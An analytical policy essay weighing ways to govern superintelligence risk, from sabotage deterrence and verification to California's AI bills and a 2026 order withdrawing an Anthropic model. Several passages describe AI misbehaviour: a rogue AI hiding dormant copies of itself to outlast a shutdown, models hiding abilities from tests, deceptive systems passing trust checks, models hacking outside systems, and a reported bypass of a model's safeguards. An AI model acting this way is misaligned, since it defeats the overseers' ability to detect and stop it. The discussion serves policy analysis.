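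"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It says the plan depends on China doing nothing while the United States prepares to dominate it, and that a giant national data centre would be easy to find and attack.

MAIM needs no neutral examiner or world laboratory, because each country relies on its own spies and weapons. Whether it deters anyone depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a bid for dominance is worth V to a government if it works, and costs K if rivals wreck it. If d is the chance that rivals notice in time, and s is the chance that their sabotage then works, the bid is worth making when

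(1 − d × s) × V > d × s × K

In an invented example with V = 100 and K = 50, sabotage has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to deter a bid. If rivals notice 90% of bids and can stop 90% of those, they stop 81% overall, which is enough. If better defences mean that rivals can stop only 70% of the bids they notice, the overall figure falls to 63% and a bid becomes worthwhile. Carlsmith considers the arrangement dangerously unstable partly because every country would be trying to build such defences.

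Poor intelligence about rivals' AI projects would weaken deterrence in the same way. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this difficulty. For example, a decisive improvement in an algorithm could look like an ordinary week at a research lab. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that the scheme also depends on a stage of AI progress that rivals can both detect and interrupt before anyone builds AI smarter than humans.

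False alarms could start a war. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Real alarms would then occur in 4.5% of years and false ones in about 4.8%. If a government attacked after every alarm, slightly more than half of its attacks would be against a country that was not making a bid.

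Past behaviour gives mixed support to the idea that great powers will act to stop a rival from gaining dominance. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel are widely believed to have damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with a computer worm around 2010. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States didn't attack the Soviet bomb programme between 1945 and 1949, although it stood to lose its monopoly on atomic bombs. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. However, American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb several years later than it came, and neither the Soviet Union nor China was about to gain the kind of dominance that Hendrycks and his coauthors fear.

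Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is among the sceptics. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, so it is better to make the threats stable and predictable. That is a good reason to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage instead of a treaty, because a treaty can use the same threat as a last resort. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that countries in an agreement to halt AI development should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

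MAIM would also leave most of the world with little influence. The United States and China could sabotage each other's projects, but countries such as Brazil and Kenya would have to rely on their judgment. The two governments would also have to watch their own companies closely, because a rival might treat a private training run as a national bid for dominance and attack it.

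## Can the risk be lowered at less cost and with less concentration of power?

Some measures would lower the risk from AI without a worldwide pause or a state monopoly on research. Societies could get better at withstanding attacks and accidents. Inspectors could check that companies follow a rule without seeing their secrets. Governments could prepare emergency powers without activating them, or ban superintelligence without restricting ordinary AI. All of these would cost less than a pause or a monopoly, but the least costly would also do the least to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

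### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people still in control. They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can have powerful AI, such as licences, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models.

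Their main objection is that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions effective. Restrictions would also leave the world relying on a few models, and a flaw in one could affect everything built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

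Narayanan and Kapoor would instead protect institutions such as the free press, require more transparency from developers, and build early-warning systems. They think these steps would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also cautiously favour open-weight models, more competition between companies, and several regulators instead of one. These last three measures would spread power the most, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such measures could make a superintelligence harder to control.

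The Knight Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* takes its main example from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and repaired it faster. For biological weapons, a similar approach would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not a plotter used AI.

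None of this requires anyone to control AI companies. Taxpayers and the hospitals, schools and power companies that need better defences would pay for much of it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect resilience to be far less burdensome than strict restrictions, but they admit that governments have done little to build it. They suspect this is because resilience needs many agencies and legislators to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. The neglected stockpile of masks fits this explanation, since it was cheap but needed both officials and Congress to act.

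Resilience also may not stop a superintelligence. Better software helps protect a hospital from a criminal with an AI assistant, but much less from a system that finds weaknesses faster than people can fix them. Nielsen points out that defence often depends on a response by the whole of society, and institutions move more slowly than technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up many kinds of defensive technology, but he acknowledges that this doesn't yet deal with superintelligence. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, adds that some inventions may be so cheap to make and so destructive that the only defence is never to discover them.

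Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI takeover much more speculative than misuse. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. A system that hid its intentions could pass those tests, but they see deception as an engineering problem that better AI will help solve. If they are wrong about deception, resilience alone won't be enough.

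### Making a shutdown bearable

Better preparation might also make leaders more willing to switch off a dangerous AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes three levels of emergency response. The mildest affects at most one data centre. A more serious one shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the internet. The most severe cuts off electricity and shuts down factories, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Leaders who expect a shutdown to cause a disaster will hesitate to order it, so Gruetzemacher wants countries to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance.

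Suppose an AI that has escaped control would kill 100 million people, and that a shutdown would certainly stop it but would itself kill 20 million. Leaders who care only about the number of deaths should order the shutdown if they think the danger is more than 20% likely to be real. If better preparation cuts the deaths from a shutdown to 2 million, that threshold falls to 2%. A warning that they think has a 10% chance of being right would therefore justify a shutdown only with the better preparation.

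Nobody seems to have tested whether officials would behave this way. The preparation would also be useful in other disasters, but Gruetzemacher notes that no country has acted on the research about feeding people after a catastrophe. Making shutdowns less harmful could also make them easier to abuse. Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access for about five days during the protests of early 2011, and it might have kept the country offline for longer if banks and businesses could have operated without the internet.

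Gruetzemacher also wants to prevent people from permanently losing control. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from people, and power stations could have physical off switches that hackers can't reach. The switches would leave control with whoever runs each station, but the robot permissions could concentrate power, because a government that issued them could disable every robot in the country, including its opponents'.

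Even a well-prepared country has to detect a rogue AI before it can respond, and Gruetzemacher's plan does not cover detection. The AI might also hide dormant copies of itself on ordinary phones and computers, then restart when the shutdown ended.

### Checking one fact without seeing the rest

Cryptography may let inspectors check whether someone is following a rule without giving them access to everything else. SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, is a working example. A customer's order may be a trade secret, and a full list of dangerous sequences could help a terrorist, so the service has to compare the two without revealing either. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

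1. The company making the DNA divides the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several separate servers.
3. The servers scramble the disguised piece with a secret key. Each server holds only a share of the key, and a set number of them, such as three out of five, must take part.
4. The company removes its disguise, which leaves a scrambled version of the original piece. The same piece always produces the same scrambled version.
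5. A database compares this with a list of dangerous sequences that the servers scrambled in the same way, and tells the company whether any match.

The process does not reveal the customer's order to the servers, and it reveals almost nothing about a harmless order to the database. The pieces are so short that, without the secret key, someone could scramble every possible piece and work out the list by comparing the results.

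In a trial on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders, the system blocked 0.41% of genes and raised no random false alarms. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 worth of central hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for five years. Most companies would need only a $2,000 computer of their own.

SecureDNA's security depends as much on its engineering as on its cryptography. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could get around the limits on searching the database without breaking the cryptography. The developers have since fixed the main flaw. Someone could also avoid the system by buying a DNA synthesis machine for less than $50,000 or ordering from a company that doesn't screen.

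AI inspectors could use a related method called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one ball is red and another green, without telling him which is which. Ben puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

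An AI company could publish a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if the model changes but doesn't reveal how the model works. It could then prove that the model with this fingerprint came from an approved training process. Producing such a proof takes a lot of computation, though checking it is easy. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of extra training on a small part of an existing model took about 17 seconds, and checking the proof on a laptop took 0.008 seconds. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take almost two days.

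Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models. The tests in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cover models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. They also use artificial data and add up the time for separate operations instead of proving a whole training run. Specialised hardware could make proofs cheaper, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that developers had reported machine-learning tests for only three of 20 such designs.

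Even a perfect proof about one training run doesn't rule out another that the company never declared. Measuring electricity use helps less than the earlier experiment with a sensor on a single chip might suggest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation a cheating operator could run without changing the power readings. In the worst case, the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under tightly controlled conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

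Undeclared data centres are an even harder problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, but may miss smaller ones. As AI needs less compute, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of enforcement do. They still think good verification would make an agreement more popular, because permitted work could continue.

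Another drawback of private verification is that inspectors need to know what to ask. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, described questioning AI companies for a public report. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could remove information from the report. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. Complete openness about research, as in Plan A, would let outsiders spot problems that nobody had thought to ask about, but it would also expose companies' secrets and give up much of America's lead.

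Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would limit inspections to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so small users would not be inspected. They suggest combining technical checks with whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, which need little new equipment. But they warn that verification could concentrate power if nobody restrains the people who run it.

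According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the most useful technology for checking compliance with treaties is also the furthest from ready. One estimate is that monitoring built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. Devices that inspectors attach to existing chips could be ready sooner, but they also have unsolved problems.

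### Powers that wait for evidence

Governments could also pass laws now with restrictions that take effect only if agreed evidence appears. For example, companies might need approval for large training runs once independent tests show that an AI can do the work of a whole AI research team without supervision. Until then, the law would cost little more than the salaries of testers and inspectors. People who doubt the danger might accept the law because they don't expect the restrictions to take effect.

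*Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that governments should build the capacity to respond before they know which response they will need, because AI might transform society within ten years and nobody knows what abilities it will have or what dangers it will bring. Nielsen also expects that a major AI disaster would make people consider measures that now seem unrealistic, and thinks the ideas should be ready beforehand.

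Evidence could easily arrive too late, though. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Suppose that continues, and that models become dangerous at some level of training compute. If officials need a year to respond, the law has to take effect at a quarter of that level, or at a sixteenth if they need two years. Better algorithms would require an even lower level. The earlier the restrictions begin, the more harmless models they affect, and nobody knows exactly where the danger starts.

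The evidence might also stay inside a company. European law requires some AI developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important limits. It argues that incidents like a recent one involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind.

Some emergencies could also unfold faster than people can make decisions. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers for problems such as AI systems interacting in unexpected ways. Stock exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when sensors detect dangerous conditions. AI companies could install similar switches now without much political difficulty. But Gruetzemacher thinks automatic switches are generally unsuitable for shutting down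 whole power grids, because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

A law that takes effect only once there is evidence still gives a future government new powers, as Bostrom's switched-off surveillance network would. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, makes it harder to keep those powers without a good reason. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then renewed them repeatedly. After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress narrowed it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020. The expiry date didn't prevent the abuse, but it gave legislators regular chances to stop it.

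Restrictions on AI that end on a fixed date could expire just as the danger is growing. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping incident reporting and independent testing in place after that date.

Dividing oversight could also prevent abuse, much as SecureDNA divides its key. Suppose each of five independent bodies has a 20% chance of approving an abusive order and a 90% chance of approving a justified one. The number of approvals that the law requires makes a big difference:

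| Approval needed from | Chance that an abusive order goes ahead | Chance that a justified order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 20% | 90% |
| Any three of the five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of the five bodies works better than relying on one body in both cases. Requiring all five to approve prevents nearly all abuse but often blocks action in a real emergency. The figures are based on the bodies deciding independently, which they would not do if the same president appointed them all. Ansari also found no working version of a system that requires several governments to approve a training run. The designers of such a system would have to decide, for example, what happens when a government doesn't answer.

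### Banning superintelligence but not data centres

A ban could also cost less if it covered only the most dangerous systems. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, opposes both deregulation and a ban on new American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would respond to a data centre ban by improving their algorithms, using existing data centres, or building new ones abroad. They cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. They also argue that the ban would weaken the American economy and armed forces while China carried on.

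Leahy and Alfour want every country to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity". Because its "precursors", such as chips and today's most capable models, have many other uses, they propose an international agreement to regulate and monitor these instead. The rules would take effect only after enough countries had joined, so no country would have to go first and hope that others followed.

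A ban on superintelligence alone would let people keep using today's AI, including in medicine and science. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could cure most of what kills people, the ban would prevent the largest benefits as well as the largest danger. It would also do little to stop people from using existing AI to make weapons or seize power.

Deciding what the law forbids is harder than it sounds. Nobody can safely build a system to find out whether it could outcompete humanity, so a workable ban has to rely on something that inspectors can measure earlier. Each option has a weakness:

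| What the law bans | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | Inspectors may be sure only after someone has built it |
| Training above a set amount of computation | Better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous |
| Models that score too well on certain tests | A model may hide its abilities, and the tests may measure the wrong ones |
| AI that improves AI without supervision | Companies already use AI to write software, so it's hard to say where the ban begins |

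Bills to ban superintelligence face the same problem. Limits on training also have loopholes, several of which Ansari describes. A developer can train an existing model further, teach a new model to copy a more powerful one, or give a finished model more computing power to work through each problem. A law that closed all these loopholes would cover a lot of ordinary research and business.

ControlAI's proposal would ban only superintelligence, but the people enforcing the ban could have a say over much of the economy. Leahy and Alfour suggest that countries might face export controls if they build data centres above a certain size. They also suggest sanctions for countries that automate too much of their economies, which would require someone to decide how much automation to allow.

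### Who can afford to comply?

Audits and licences are much less drastic than bans, but they can still concentrate power by making it harder for small companies to compete. Suppose every developer has to spend $5 million on an audit and a licence before training a model. That adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but doubles the cost of a $5 million one. A large company can also afford to employ lawyers and safety staff and to wait six months for approval, while a start-up might run out of money.

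Narayanan and Kapoor expect licences for powerful AI, among other restrictions, to reduce competition. A licence is usually a bigger obstacle than an audit because the company can't begin until officials agree. An audit may let the company continue while examiners work, so it is less useful if the model is already dangerous.

Governments can exempt small projects. If the law in the example didn't apply to training runs that cost less than $50 million, the $5 million charge would never add more than 10% to the cost of a run. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Some researchers want to raise this threshold to 10²⁶ because leading developers now use far more compute than they did when the EU set it.

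But an exemption gives companies a reason to stay just below the limit, and it gets riskier as algorithms improve. If the cost of training a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost less than $3 million in two years, and the law will no longer cover it. Lowering the limit could reduce this danger, but the law would then cover more of the small companies that the exemption is meant to protect.

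Cheaper checks would avoid some of this conflict. SecureDNA is free for companies to use, and a small DNA synthesis machine can run its software on a $50 computer. Auditing an AI model takes much more human judgement, but governments could pay the auditors. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and companies could no longer choose a lenient auditor.

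## Do these costs explain which AI measures governments have adopted?

Cost and power explain much about what kind of AI rules governments have adopted, but less about when. By early December 2026, California required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and six companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Bills to ban superintelligence had not become law in the United States or Britain, and neither had the stricter federal rules that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But officials don't always avoid drastic measures. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

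| Measure | Main burden | Who would gain power? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, yearly outside audits, a way to shut models down, lawsuits | State officials | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports | State officials, slightly | In force |
| Order against Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | One company and its customers lose its newest models | The president's officials | Lifted after 18 days |
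| White House Accord (September 2026) | Safety teams, auditors and board reviews | Almost nobody | Signed, but voluntary |
| US and UK bills to ban superintelligence (2026) | Loss of whatever superintelligence could do for people | Whoever enforces the ban | Not law |
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | The same loss, plus a pause on advanced AI | The federal government | Not law |
| Amodei's outline (November 2026) | Tests, evaluators inside companies, waiting periods | Federal regulators, who could block models | An outline only |

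Governments were generally most likely to adopt the measures that required least of companies. By itself, this is weak evidence that costs explain which measures were adopted. Congress enacts only one or two of every hundred bills introduced, so most proposals fail regardless of their costs. The latest proposals are also only weeks or months old. Comparisons between similar measures and the reasons opponents gave are better evidence.

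### Two California bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on them exactly a year apart. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

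Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, although he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He argued that it would burden harmless uses of large models while missing small models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a "false sense of security".

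Most of the other prominent objections were also about the remedy. OpenAI warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, feared that it would discourage companies from releasing the open-weight models that academics rely on. But some opponents disputed the danger. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination.

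Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, after legislators agreed to bring their stricter version closer to California's.

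A class action over a security incident at OpenAI already cites SB 53 to argue that the company can't excuse itself on the grounds that its AI acted autonomously, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 are the best evidence for the cost explanation. The bills had the same author and covered mostly the same companies, and Newsom signed the one that imposed a smaller burden. But the case for acting had also become somewhat stronger. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report found growing evidence that AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The report also recommended transparency, which made a transparency bill easier for him to defend politically. SB 53 probably lowers the risk by less than SB 1047 would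 have, so its passage doesn't show that it achieves more relative to the burden it imposes.

### A voluntary agreement in Washington

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, stop them from hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have independent board members review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

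The accord set no dates either. The White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

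Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

The accord calls for outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. Companies may find an audit much easier to accept if they can choose the auditor and can't be fined for the results. So a large part of a rule's cost comes from how strictly it is enforced.

The administration also made sure the accord wouldn't slow the industry's growth. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same time and said he would create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating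 them. Other governments have shown a similar preference. In 2026 all the G20 members, including China, endorsed a non-binding American framework that favours light regulation and no new agencies.

### Did opponents of binding rules dispute the danger?

Trump's objections combined doubts about the remedy with optimism about the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he vowed not to "stifle" AI. He also told reporters that models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. He expected people to use advanced models for good, and the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department to catch those who didn't. This assumes that the main danger is criminals, whom police can arrest after the fact, but arrests wouldn't help against an AI that nobody controls.

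Some people who distrust regulation support the accord, which also fits the cost explanation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called this form of self-regulation a positive step in many ways but noted that it left questions unanswered.

Amodei's outline would go much further than the accord. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what it asks for:

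1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers that they license, check each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
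4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own abilities without people. For example, companies might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. The law moderates how quickly AI advances across the whole industry.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Fixed costs do favour large companies, but the charge of capture concerns who would benefit from the plan, not whether AI is safe.

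Opponents of regulation often say that it would help China overtake the United States. Amodei shares that worry but wants to combine regulation at home with tighter controls on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for companies' secrets. A joint slowdown would be another answer, but Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Still, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would cost little and give neither country power over the other. Amodei welcomed this.

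People who want a ban think Amodei's plan is too weak. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are promoting a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports AI safety experts' concern that Amodei's rules would still allow dangerous progress. Supporters of a ban disagree with Amodei partly about the danger, because a waiting period is enough only if careful developers can make superintelligence safe.

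Most of these opponents of binding rules disputed the remedy more than the danger. Solution aversion could still have influenced them, since public statements are no better than interviews at revealing it.

### Would the public accept slower AI?

Polls suggest that it would, at least in principle. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up.

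In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. Of these, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was high even though the question mentioned slower development, but the rules also covered data security, which is popular for other reasons.

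A smaller majority supports stopping superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought either that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI or that nobody should until it is provably safe and controllable. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans.

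Support for AI regulation looks much weaker when a poll question emphasizes the costs. In late August 2024, the AI Policy Institute polled about 1,000 California voters on SB 1047, describing it as a law that would require safety tests and hold developers liable for catastrophic harm. Voters supported it by 70% to 13%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, ran a poll that described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and companies leaving with their jobs and investment. Only 28% of its respondents supported the bill, and 46% opposed it.

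That 42-point gap is too large to attribute to the costs alone. Each sponsor had a stake in the answer, and the Chamber's question exaggerated the threat to small start-ups, few of which could have afforded a $100 million training run. The question also mentioned money and bureaucrats together, so the result doesn't show which put people off. A fair test would give everyone the same neutral description and add an accurate list of costs for a randomly chosen half. All these polls predate the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

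If public opinion decided policy, the United States would probably already have binding rules on AI. Support for slowing AI was high in 2023, when people had seen much less of what it could do. But the people who would lose most from regulation care about it intensely, while most voters have other priorities. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters in the November midterms had sent a message that they were unhappy about AI. But election results can't show which remedy they wanted.

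### The order to withdraw Claude Fable

The US government's action against Claude Fable 5 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that officials avoid costly remedies that concentrate power. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a restricted group of organisations access to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards.

Three days later Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next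 day.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which gave them access to its hacking abilities. The National Security Agency examined the finding and agreed that someone could remove the safeguards. Sacks claimed that Amodei had played down the problem and refused to fix it, and an official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response.

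Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Its statement is first-hand evidence of what the order required, but Anthropic was not neutral about whether the order was justified.

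The order was expensive for Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, but it cost the government very little and needed no vote in Congress. It also increased the power of the officials who issued it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known time that the United States had used export-control powers in this way. Officials have less reason to object to concentrated power when they are the ones who gain it, so their reluctance isn't a reliable safeguard. The power condition is therefore likely to restrain a government mainly when a legislature, a court or a rival country can refuse.

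The order is weaker evidence about extinction risk, because the government was worried about cyberattacks and had been fighting Anthropic for months. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found in March that the record supported an inference of illegal retaliation, but an appeals court sided with the government in April. Hostility towards Anthropic may help explain why officials acted so quickly.

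The dispute also ended with a cheaper remedy. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating methods of bypassing safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the threat of another shutdown could have interfered with the sale.

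Such a threat can make a promise less voluntary than it looks. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that a new government process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, although many of its details were confidential. A company might cooperate with an informal process because it fears an order, and outsiders would find that power harder to challenge than a published law. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process set out in law, and Amodei repeated this in November.

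### Why AI companies came to favour slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

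One reason was how quickly AI had improved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI also takes over AI research, the next models could arrive before anyone has learned to control the current ones. Amodei described political institutions as very slow by comparison.

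Companies had also begun to have serious accidents. OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's, and Basu reports that executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Such accidents bring lawsuits and worry investors, so companies had business as well as safety reasons to be cautious. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

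A company also loses much less by slowing down with its competitors than by slowing down alone. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks very substantial. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by delaying six weeks alone, but would keep the whole lead if a law delayed every company by six weeks.

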